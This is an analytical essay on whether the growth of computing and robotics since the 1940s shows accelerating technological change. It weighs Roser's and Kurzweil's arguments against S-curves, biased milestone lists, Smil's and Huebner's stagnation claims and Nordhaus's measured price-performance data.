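# The growth of computing and robotics since the 1940s as evidence for accelerating technological change

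## The argument from the history of computers and robots

Accelerating change is the idea that technology develops faster today than in the past and will develop faster still in the future. Its proponents often start with computers. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, turned 80 in 2026, so nearly the whole history of electronic computers fits within one long human life. They make a similar argument about robots, since the word "robot" first appeared in print in 1920 and millions of robots now work in factories.

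Max Roser made the argument clearly in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022). He begins with how recent computing technology is. The first digital computers appeared about eight decades ago, punch cards were still the main storage in the 1970s, and the mobile phones of the 1990s were bulky, with tiny green displays. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon built Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse that could find its way out of a labyrinth and remember the route. By 2022 Google's language model PaLM could explain jokes. Roser concludes from this history that "the most profound changes are yet to come", and he sees "no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon".

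A companion essay, Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), applies the same reasoning to 3.4 million years of technological history. About 2.4 million years passed between the first stone tools and the control of fire, and several thousand between agriculture, writing and the wheel. Only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. Roser also argues that, because intelligence drives innovation, artificial intelligence could compress decades of change into a year or less.

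Written out as an inference, the argument has four premises:

- Computing changed quickly in the past.
- The change was speeding up, and not just carrying on.
- Computing is a fair sample of technology in general.
- Whatever caused the change will go on operating.

The prediction that technology as a whole will change faster and faster depends on all of these premises. The more modest claim that computers may change daily life a great deal within the next few decades requires only that past change was fast and that its causes persist. Roser makes both claims, and the evidence for the modest one is much better.

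### From ENIAC to the IBM PC

Few people dispute that computing changed quickly. The dates here come from the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* and its entries *1947*, *1958* and *1959*. ENIAC went on public view in 1946. It filled more than 1,000 square feet, weighed 30 tons and ran on about 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass devices that then switched electric current. On 16 December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs made the first working transistor, a small solid device that could replace a tube. On 12 September 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit with all its components in semiconductor material. The next July, Robert Noyce of Fairchild filed a patent for a version that factories could make in volume. In 1971, Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor, put a computer's central processor on a chip with 2,250 transistors.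 The Kenbak-1, one of the earliest personal computers, went on sale that year for $750 and sold 40 units. In 1975, hobbyists swamped the maker of the Altair 8800 kit with orders. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and Tandy's TRS-80 followed in 1977. Tandy had expected to sell 3,000 machines in a year but sold 10,000 in a month. IBM introduced its Personal Computer in 1981.

That is a great deal of change for 35 years, but finding out whether the pace was rising requires a quantity and its rate of growth. The terms used to describe growth are confusing.

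### Exponential growth and accelerating growth

A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 200 in year 2, 400 in year 4 and 800 in year 6. The increases get larger each time (100, then 200, then 400), so growth is speeding up in the everyday sense, but the percentage rate stays constant at about 41 per cent a year. Growth by a constant percentage per period is called exponential growth. In symbols, A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting value and k is the continuous growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or roughly 0.69/k, so it is constant because k is.

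Accelerating growth, in the stricter sense that the argument requires, means that the percentage rate rises and so the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the quantity passes through the same values as before, but takes four years to go from 100 to 200, another two years to reach 400 and another year to reach 800.

If the doubling times kept halving, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on would add up to 8, and the quantity would pass every finite number before year 8. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can accelerate without ever reaching one. If the doubling times were instead four divided by each whole number in turn (4, 2, 4/3, 1, 4/5 and so on), they would still fall towards zero, but their sum would have no upper limit, so the quantity would never become infinite. Ord's example, in which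 the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the quantity (dA/dt = A log A), behaves this way. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A singularity in a model marks a date before which the model must stop fitting.

A logarithmic scale shows whether a growth rate is constant or rising. It spaces numbers by their ratios, so the distance from 100 to 200 equals the distance from 200 to 400. The base-10 logarithms of 100, 200, 400 and 800 are about 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so a quantity that doubles every two years climbs about 0.3 every two years and forms a straight line. In algebraic terms, the natural logarithm of A₀eᵏᵗ is ln A₀ + kt, a line with slope k. In the accelerating series, the same climb of 0.3 takes four years, then two, then one, so the line bends upward. A straight line on a logarithmic chart, however steep, is therefore evidence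 of a constant growth rate and against acceleration over the years it covers.

Ordinary charts mislead in the other direction, by making steady percentage growth look like a sudden acceleration. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Sidebar* (2016) gives the example of a start-up with $1,000 of sales in its first year and a doubling every year after that. Over twelve years the curve lies almost flat and then shoots up near the end, although sales grew by 100 per cent every year. A chart of the first eight years alone has the same bend, now near year 8. A curve can even steepen while its percentage growth rate falls. MathBench, a teaching site at the University of Maryland, uses the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The gaps between them widen, but the ratio of each number to the one before falls from 4 to 2.25 and eventually to 1.44.

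By these definitions, two of the best-known series in computing show opposite trends. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. According to Science News' *Now that computers connect us all, for better and worse, what's next?*, the number doubled every year from 1959 to 1965. In 1975 Moore expected it to double every two years. That held for decades, but the pace has since slowed again. Growth was fast, but it decelerated as the doubling time lengthened.

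Roser's main series measures the computation developers use to train an AI system, and its growth rate did rise. For six decades the amount doubled about every 20 months, growing by roughly 50 per cent a year. Since about 2010 it has doubled about every six months, quadrupling each year. His comparison of individual systems is consistent with this. PaLM took more than five million times as much training computation as AlexNet had ten years earlier, which is about 22 doublings, or one every five and a half months.

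This is the essay's best support for the claim that change was speeding up, but it is limited. Roser describes two constant rates of growth with one break between them, and a single break is weak evidence for a law under which doubling times keep shrinking. Some of the increase must also have come from higher spending, since a company can multiply its training computation by buying more chips of the same quality. PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Roser expects growth in training computation to fall back to the pace of Moore's law, and cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that this will most likely happen in the early 2030s.

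Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human scores on standard tests, while later skills took only a few years. Roser also warns against making too much of this sign of acceleration, because it depends partly on when testing began. If researchers had started testing language understanding earlier, progress there would look much slower.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

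The premise that the causes will persist is harder to check, because growth that is about to slow can look just like growth that will continue. Many things that spread or grow follow an S-curve, also called a logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity, r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. When N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the equation is approximately dN/dt = rN, which describes exponential growth. As N approaches K, the term in brackets approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

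*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) illustrates the curve with r = 0.1 and K = 100. The two paths below use those values and a starting level of 1.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 148.4 | 60.0 |
| 60 | 403.4 | 80.3 |

After twenty years and a sevenfold increase, the exponential path is about 6 per cent above the S-curve, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 50 it is two and a half times as high. For the S-curve, the ratio of N to the distance still to go, K − N, grows exponentially throughout, so it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But calculating this ratio requires knowing the ceiling, K.

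Estimates of a ceiling from early data are unreliable and tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes how a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, whatever software is used. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, who has probably fitted more such curves than anyone. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent. The American figure is now around 92 per cent. Modis had offered his number as notional, but the error is still a reason for caution about predicting an imminent plateau from a chart.

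The early part of a curve cannot show whether growth will last, so both sides need other reasons for their views. Some limits are known. The share of households using a technology cannot exceed 100 per cent, and engineers can estimate the minimum size of a transistor. Nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a limit, or what it would be. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up everything depending on them. In their account, technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. Roser's point about machine intelligence is in effect a reason to expect acceleration, but it rests on what AI may be able to do for research and would be just as strong or weak if chips had improved at half the speed.

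### From computing to technology in general

The remaining step, from computers to technology in general, relies on a biased sample, since people chose computing because it grew so fast. A century earlier, the obvious choice was coal. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration" for technology at large. He later extended the law to thought, and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

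Even within computing, the benefits to people may grow at a different rate from the hardware. If the benefit is proportional to the number of transistors, exponential growth at a constant rate is enough to make future gains much larger than past ones. Two doublings from 100 to 400 add 300, and the next doubling alone adds 400. If the benefit instead grows with the number of doublings, the same chips deliver steady improvement without acceleration. Roser's remark that the most profound changes lie ahead fits more easily with the first case, but a chart of transistors or training computation does not show which case is correct.

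Fisher and Severini call the people who expect such change "transformationalists". They include the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil with his "law of accelerating returns", Sam Altman of OpenAI and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, all of whom treat the growth of chips as a pattern for technology generally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such change is likely if present trends continue. The "skeptics" include Modis, who thinks Kurzweil's exponential is the middle of an S-curve, and economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who declines to forecast the effects of AI more than ten years out. The disagreement continues in newer work. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) presents a coming singularity as the continuation of a speed-up as old as evolution, while *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the development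 of AI as a series of logistic curves.

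## What dates and lists of milestones show

The simplest evidence for accelerating change is a list of milestones whose dates get closer together. How convincing the list looks depends on which milestones it includes. The history of robots shows this well because the dates themselves are hardly disputed.

### The word "robot" and the first factory robot

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek made the word "robot" famous, but his brother Josef, a painter, came up with it. Karel told the story in the newspaper Lidové noviny on 24 December 1933. He had gone to Josef with an idea for a play about artificial workers, but didn't know what to call them. He had thought of "Labori" but found it a bit bookish, or "a bit literal" in the translation in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022). Josef, who was painting and had a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them robots. The Czech *robota* means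 forced labour, the kind that serfs owed their lords.

The play *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots) was published in 1920 and premiered in January 1921. Its robots can pass for human, and the factory assembles them from tissues grown from synthetic organic matter rather than from metal. In an interview that appears in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, Čapek explained that their inventor wanted to create a man "in the chemical and biological, not mechanical sense". According to *robot / android* (2025), an article on the history of the two words, by 1927 people were using "robot" for machines that looked nothing like humans, and in 1930 London's automatic traffic signals were called robots. The labour historian Tobias Higbie, in Michigan Public's *A play about the revolt of human workers* (2025), links this shift in meaning to fears in the 1930s that new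 factory machinery would put people out of work.

So 1920 is only the date when the word "robot" gained a new meaning. John Paget had already used it in English in 1839, for the labour that Hungarian peasants owed as rent. The idea of an artificial human is older still. In Jewish legend, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague made a golem, a servant of mud, and in 1738 Parisians could see a mechanical figure that played the flute. The word's new meaning changed no technology, and engineers could have built the same machines at the same time under another name.

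The industrial robot began with the American inventor George Devol, who filed a patent in 1954 for a programmable machine that moved objects from one place to another. In 1961 General Motors put the first Unimate, a mechanical arm based on Devol's idea, to work in a New Jersey plant. The patent filing came 34 years after the play, and the factory robot came seven years after the filing. The result depends on which dates are chosen, and these three suggest acceleration. The table adds the flute player and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002.

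| Dates chosen | Gaps in years | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Flute player 1738, word 1920, patent filing 1954, Unimate 1961 | 182, 34, 7 | Rapid acceleration |
| Word 1920, Unimate 1961, Roomba 2002 | 41, 41 | Steady pace |
| Patent filing 1954, Unimate 1961, Roomba 2002 | 7, 41 | Slowdown |

In the first row, each gap is about a fifth of the one before. If the pattern had continued, the next gaps would have been about 17 months and then three months, and robotics would have reached infinitely many milestones by the end of 1962. The 66 years between the Wright brothers' flight and the moon landing are weak evidence for the same reason. In the 57 years since the landing, nobody has set foot anywhere farther away.

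### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's data

A long list of milestones compiled by many people should be harder to slant toward a conclusion than three or four chosen dates. This is the appeal of a chart that Ray Kurzweil published in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which combines fifteen lists of "paradigm shifts", from the origin of the universe to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Evenly spaced events would form a level line. Kurzweil's points fall along a slope, because the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years or more for events billions of years ago to decades for recent events.

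Much of that slope follows from the way the chart works. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list has already happened. No point can therefore lie above the diagonal, which itself falls towards the present. A short list that runs from the Big Bang to the internet also has to crowd its events towards the end. If 25 events were spread evenly over 15 billion years, they would be 600 million years apart, and the list would have no room for humans or the printing press.

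Kurzweil's chart displays milestones that Theodore Modis had collected for his own work, as Modis pointed out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Modis is the physicist and forecaster whose low estimate for internet use appeared in the previous section. By his own account, only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. He had supplied the dates for one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the material was also weak from the start, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

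Modis had used the lists to measure change, in arbitrary units. The method in Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, starts from a definition: the importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT the time to the next milestone, the complexity added is

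ΔC = I / ΔT.

With I set to 1, each milestone's score is 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. Modern physics, cars and aeroplanes, grouped at about 1900, score 1/50, or 0.02, because the next milestone (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) came 50 years later. The first cities score 0.00016, because his dates put them about 6,100 years before the wheel and writing. By this measure, the 1900 milestone added about 120 times as much complexity as the first cities. That ratio is calculated from the dates alone, without any measurement of cities or physics, so any fault in the choice of dates affects it.

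Modis sorted 302 entries into 28 clusters, using time bins that widen logarithmically into the past, and fitted two curves to the results. Under the exponential, successive milestones would arrive after 13.4 years, then 6.3, then 3.0, then 1.4, so all possible change would be over by 2026. The other curve, the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve, peaked around 1990 and declined slowly afterwards. The bell curve fitted only somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30, and Modis preferred it partly because the exponential's forecast was absurd.

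Theodore Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. But Modis himself judged what counted as a milestone. A supporter of the exponential trend could have nominated the smartphone, deep learning or CRISPR gene editing, and the method has no rule for rejecting them.

Modis's own curve put the next milestone at about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as having arrived in 2023, ten years early, and refits the curve, which now puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052. The peak of human complexity, formerly at about 1990, now falls three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2016. Both papers place the peak within a few years of the author's own time. The good statistical fit is weaker evidence than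 it looks, because the curve has three adjustable constants and, by Modis's account, the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance on, largely determine the forecast.

Three people have read overlapping data as showing an explosion, a peak and an inflection. The third, the historian Andrey Korotayev, re-analysed what he calls the Kurzweil–Modis series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He finds that very simple equations describe such series surprisingly well, but he takes the date at which the equations run to infinity as a probable turning point, after which the pace of change will slowly decline.

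### How uneven memory can produce acceleration

A more basic objection is that the apparent acceleration may come from how people record the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and found a major turning point at each power of two: people leaving Africa 512 lifetimes before, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on down to the personal computer at one half. He then warned readers to be skeptical of the list, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the great event it leads up to, and might be picking the history that fits. He also suggested that people may give the same amount of memory to successive periods, each twice as long as the next, which would produce such a list from any past.

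Suppose a notable event happens every five years for 1,280 years, so the pace never changes. A chronicler at the end of that time has room to list four events from the last 20 years, four from the 20 years before that, four from the 40 years before that, and so on, doubling the period each time.

| Years ago | Events that happened | Events in the chronicle | Average gap in the chronicle (years) |
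|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 20–40 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 40–80 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 80–160 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 160–320 | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| 320–640 | 64 | 4 | 80 |
| 640–1,280 | 128 | 4 | 160 |

Of the 256 events, 28 remain on the list. Readers would see the gap between great events shrink from 160 years to five, which looks like a 32-fold acceleration, although events did not become more frequent. This could happen even if the chronicler got every date right. Someone who followed the same rule 500 years earlier would have produced the same pattern, shifted back 500 years.

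Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 listing Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each later gap were half the one before, the remaining gaps would add up to another 24 years, so they would shrink to zero in about 1540.

*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) measures the decay of collective memory for earthquakes, the deaths of notable people and several other kinds of event. Memory drops quickly at first and then fades slowly, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. In the slow phase, doubling an event's age therefore cuts attention by about 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the chronicler's rule. If an event's chance of entering the chronicle followed the slower law, the apparent acceleration in the table would be roughly fourfold instead of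 32-fold, plus some more from the fast early phase. This bias is real but too small to explain the whole pattern in the published lists. Whether a law fitted to modern news events holds over a thousand years is unknown.

Modis takes the objection seriously. In 2012 he asked whether there might be "no acceleration at all", after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on his list beside the internet. In 2025 he gave two answers. First, if a list keeps only a handful of the most important events, their importance should last. Second, people are unlikely to have forgotten or overlooked an event of that rank since the Renaissance, the period that determines his forecast, because they recognised most such events at once.

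The first answer is fair for the distant past. Archaeologists may have missed many Stone Age inventions, but they are unlikely to have missed anything like a steam engine, and techniques clearly changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in any 200 years of the Palaeolithic. The second is weaker, because people can underrate an important invention when it first appears. The New York Times reported the transistor in 1948 in a few paragraphs of its radio column. People can also overrate new inventions, and it will be a long time before anyone can tell whether the newest entries matter as much as the printing press or only as much as Facebook.

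### Do independent lists agree?

The usual reply is that the lists agree even though they come from many people in different fields. Modis and Kurzweil both found the agreement good. Agreement alone would not settle the matter, because the historians are all contemporaries and presumably share a bias, as Schmidhuber remarks about Kurzweil's sources. But Modis printed his thirteen lists in full, so anyone can check how far they agree.

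The lists have few recent dates to compare. Only five of the thirteen date anything to the last thousand years, not counting the final entries "Present" and "Us" in two others. Several are fossil timelines that stop at early humans, and the American Museum of Natural History's list ends with Columbus. Modis says he added a list of his own partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, which only one of the other twelve lists, Carl Sagan's, addressed.

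Sagan's Cosmic Calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475. Modis worked out dates for its entries. Those from the first worms to the first frontal lobes of primates fall 620, 570, 530, 490 and 450 million years ago, and so on down to 41 million, which is one event a day for fifteen days. Those from the first dynasties of the Near East to the Renaissance fall 4,800, 4,300, 3,800 and 3,400 years ago, and so on down to 500, which is one event a second for ten seconds. Because Sagan was filling in a calendar, the pace of events jumps when its units change from days to seconds. Modis warned about this but kept the list in both studies.

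Among the fossil timelines, the Encyclopaedia Britannica's lists nine events between 420 million and 66 million years ago, from the first land plants to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The first four gaps average 35 million years and the last four about 54 million, so if anything the pace slows. The events come closer together only after that, when the list reaches the ice age and modern humans. Modis himself observed that major events in the history of life came at a roughly even rate for almost 800 million years. The acceleration on the long charts comes largely from joining a history of animals to a history of people, which the compilers record on a much finer scale.

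The dates also don't match especially well across lists. One list puts the first human use of fire at 230,000 years ago, and another puts it at 1.3 million. On a logarithmic chart that runs from five years to 15 billion, this almost sixfold disagreement takes up about a twelfth of the axis and is easy to miss.

Judgements about importance differ just as much for computers. Schmidhuber has a second list, in which the gaps between breakthroughs in computing halve each time: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's program-controlled computer two centuries later, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. He leaves out the transistor and the chip because he considers them predictable, incremental progress, whereas Modis includes the transistor in one of the great milestones of all time. If the transistor (1947) and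 the microprocessor (1971) are added to Schmidhuber's list, the gaps after the last of his early machines in 1941 become 6, 24 and 19 years, and no longer halve.

The best outside check came from a reviewer of the 2002 paper, who told Modis about thirteen "critical transitions" in a book by Richard Coren. Modis's curve fitted them very closely, but with a peak at about 1860 instead of 1990. He counted this as some corroboration but conceded that, with so few points, the agreement was fortuitous. Coren measured the ages of his last two entries back from 2140, so the date used as the present was also a matter of choice.

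The newer study still has this problem. Its 128 milestones come from Sagan, Paul Boyer (a biochemist), Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. A few eminent scientists each added one or two events after seeing the list.

The lists do agree that milestones came more often in the last ten thousand years than in the hundred thousand before them. A forecast of faster change in the coming decades needs evidence that the pace has risen within the last century or two, but the supposedly independent lists mostly have no milestones from that period. Modis's own closer look at the data in 2002 suggested that complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate through the twentieth century.

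### Chronologies that peak before 1914

Some historians think the greatest burst of technological change is already over. The best-known case for this is Vaclav Smil's *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), which argues that the years from 1867 to 1914 laid the technical foundations of modern life, and that no other period contributed nearly as much. The 1880s alone produced Edison's first power stations, the steam turbine, Karl Benz's motor car, the modern process for making aluminium, Heinrich Hertz's radio waves and Nikola Tesla's electric motor. In 1913 a German factory began making ammonia by the Haber–Bosch process, and much of the world's food now depends on fertiliser made this way. In Smil's view, most twentieth-century technology refined what these decades had started.

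Modis's data give this some unexpected support. In the 2025 study, 19 of the 128 entries fall into one cluster centred on 1896, about twice the average for a cluster. His method turns each cluster into one milestone of standard importance, so the busiest years of Smil's period get no more weight than the internet, although they would stand out in a simple count of entries.

But Smil's test favours the past. He looks for inventions with a lasting impact, and an invention from 2000 has had no chance to last a century. His test therefore makes recent decades look empty, whereas a chronicler's memory makes them look crowded. His argument works better as a comparison between 1867–1914 and the middle of the twentieth century, because inventions from both periods have had time to prove themselves. That comparison seriously challenges the view that each generation has seen more change than the last.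 American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of his later book *Invention and Innovation*, describes a growing number of scientists, scholars and investors who also believe that innovation has slowed, and that the explosive growth of digital technology has misled the public about every other field.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, tried to measure innovation by counting rather than by judgement. He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, concluded that the rate peaked in 1873 and had been falling rapidly. A model with an economic ceiling on technology fitted the data better than unlimited exponential growth. He estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent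 of the ceiling and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. Huebner also examined American patents. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that patents per head peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985, but were back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of steady exhaustion.

The result depends heavily on dividing by population. The world had roughly 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so Huebner's rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters even if the number of innovations a year had stayed the same. But people experience the innovations themselves, and a new vaccine is just as new when more people are alive to receive it. The ratio is more relevant to how productive humanity is at inventing, though Modis disputed even that use in his contribution to *Discussion of Huebner Article*. He argued that the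 people who produce innovations have become a smaller share of the world's population, because numbers grew fastest elsewhere. On that view, the average fell even though inventors were as inventive as before.

John Smart, a futurist who expects acceleration, gave another answer in Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a New Scientist article. He thought that much progress now happens "under the hood", inside machines, where people do not notice it. Huebner replied that an advance is probably minor if the chroniclers of technology do not notice it. But chroniclers need time to see what mattered, so the last few decades in any such book are likely to look sparse. This would produce part of Huebner's decline, just as forgetting produces part of Kurzweil's acceleration, though it would not easily explain a peak as early as 1873.

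Modis took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last, but *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) reports that he expected a long, slow decline mirroring the climb. Huebner forecast a much steeper decline. The blogger Dienekes (2005) summarised that forecast as putting innovation already at the level of about 1600, and at medieval levels by 2024. Testing it strictly would require a new count of innovations from an equally thorough chronicle. Still, even Modis dates a milestone as important as the printing press to 2023, one year before Huebner's forecast has innovation reaching medieval levels.

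## Measurements of the price and speed of computing

Measured prices and speeds leave less room for judgement than lists of milestones, because anyone can time a machine as it adds two numbers, look up what it cost, and compare the result with another machine's. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), makes this comparison over the longest span. It starts from a clerk with a pencil and covers 253 computing devices up to 2006.

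### How Nordhaus compared clerks with computers

His unit of computer power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Comparing machines over time is difficult because the work they did changed. Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, while people who bought a computer in 2000 wanted word processing, games or simulations that no clerk could have attempted.

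Nordhaus therefore linked a series of tests, each suited to the machines of its time. For devices up to about 1944 he compared addition times. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. For early electronic computers he used formulas that combine several features of a machine. One of them, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

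The first bracket estimates how much information the machine handles in one operation. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For Nordhaus's clerk that average is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs. The main one came from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) and included file compression, chess and face recognition. He linked the tests through machines rated on more than one scale. By this measure, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that engineers use as the standard for one million instructions per second, is about 150 million times as powerful as the clerk.

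Small errors at each join in the chained index could have added up to a large one, so Nordhaus checked the index directly. His colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell then came out as 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index, which is close for a comparison across eleven orders of magnitude.

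To get a price, Nordhaus converted the cost of buying a machine into a cost per hour. He assumed 10 per cent a year for interest, 10 per cent for depreciation and 2,000 hours of use. A $10,000 machine therefore costs $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. He added an estimate of operating costs to this, then adjusted for inflation in two ways, once with the general price level and once with wages.

His data are much better for the years after 1945, when he could use US Army technical manuals and compilations by the researchers Kenneth Knight and John McCallum. For the years before 1940 he had figures on 32 technologies, and he considered the figures for only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates of the speed of an abacus, for example, depend on the operator's skill. The Japanese champion who beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in a Tokyo contest in 1946 worked at about four and a half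 times the speed of hand calculation, but the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10 per cent above hand calculation. Estimates for other early machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

### Forty-one to forty-six doublings

Nordhaus put the total improvement since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. That is about 41 to 46 doublings, since 40 doublings multiply a quantity by about a trillion. Speed gives the low end, having risen by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion in constant dollars. It fell by a factor of 73 trillion in hours of work, because an hour's pay bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

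Over those 156 years, computing power doubled about every three and a half years on average, but the growth was uneven. It rose perhaps tenfold from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, and nearly all the remaining growth came later. A statistical test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, although the data could not clearly separate that year from the years around it. The break is far more certain than the exact pace before it, because an error of a factor of three would greatly change the tenfold pre-war gain but hardly affect a total gain in the trillions.

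Nordhaus (2001) estimated in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, that performance grew by 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every 1.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.55). The 2007 article switched to continuous growth rates. Its figure of 45 per cent a year since 1945 is equivalent to ordinary growth of 57 per cent a year, so it isn't a downward revision.

### Did the growth rate itself rise?

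An average doubling time of 1.6 years is compatible with constant growth, accelerating growth or neither. Nordhaus also estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each decade, and those rates convert into doubling times for price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys.

| Period | Fall in cost, continuous rate (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
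| Before 1945 | 0.6 | No clear trend |
| 1945–55 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 42.5 | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 |

The doubling time got longer for forty years after the war, then fell by more than two-thirds, and then rose slightly. Nordhaus found strong statistical evidence for accelerations in 1945 and 1985. He could not explain the slow period between them, and its date changed somewhat when he used his other method of dividing up the years.

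Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, described three growth curves in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray 1999). Price-performance doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after 1985. The doubling time shrank from each period to the next, so growth was accelerating in the strict sense.

Grouping Nordhaus's decades by Gray's dates gives nearly the same three growth rates as Gray's, with price-performance doubling every 7.0 years, then every 2.1 years, then every 1.0 year. But the seven-year figure averages 55 years of almost no growth with 15 years of very fast growth, so price-performance may never have doubled at that pace for any length of time. The middle figure combines two fast decades with a slow one. Gray's periods therefore make two sudden jumps and a long slowdown look like a steady acceleration. The agreement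 between Gray and Nordhaus is not independent confirmation, because Gray took data from Moravec, as did Nordhaus for his 2001 draft.

Gray attributed the yearly doubling in his last regime, since 1985, to hardware that improved by 60 per cent a year and software that improved by 40 per cent (1.6 × 1.4 is about 2.2). Hardware alone would give a doubling about every 1.5 years, the same as Nordhaus's figure for the decade after the war.

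### The slowdown after 2005

Both series stop soon after the fastest decades on record. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, a doubling time of about 1.2 years. But over the last six to eight of those years, growth had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of three to almost five years. The group later added data up to 2017 and found the same slow pace.

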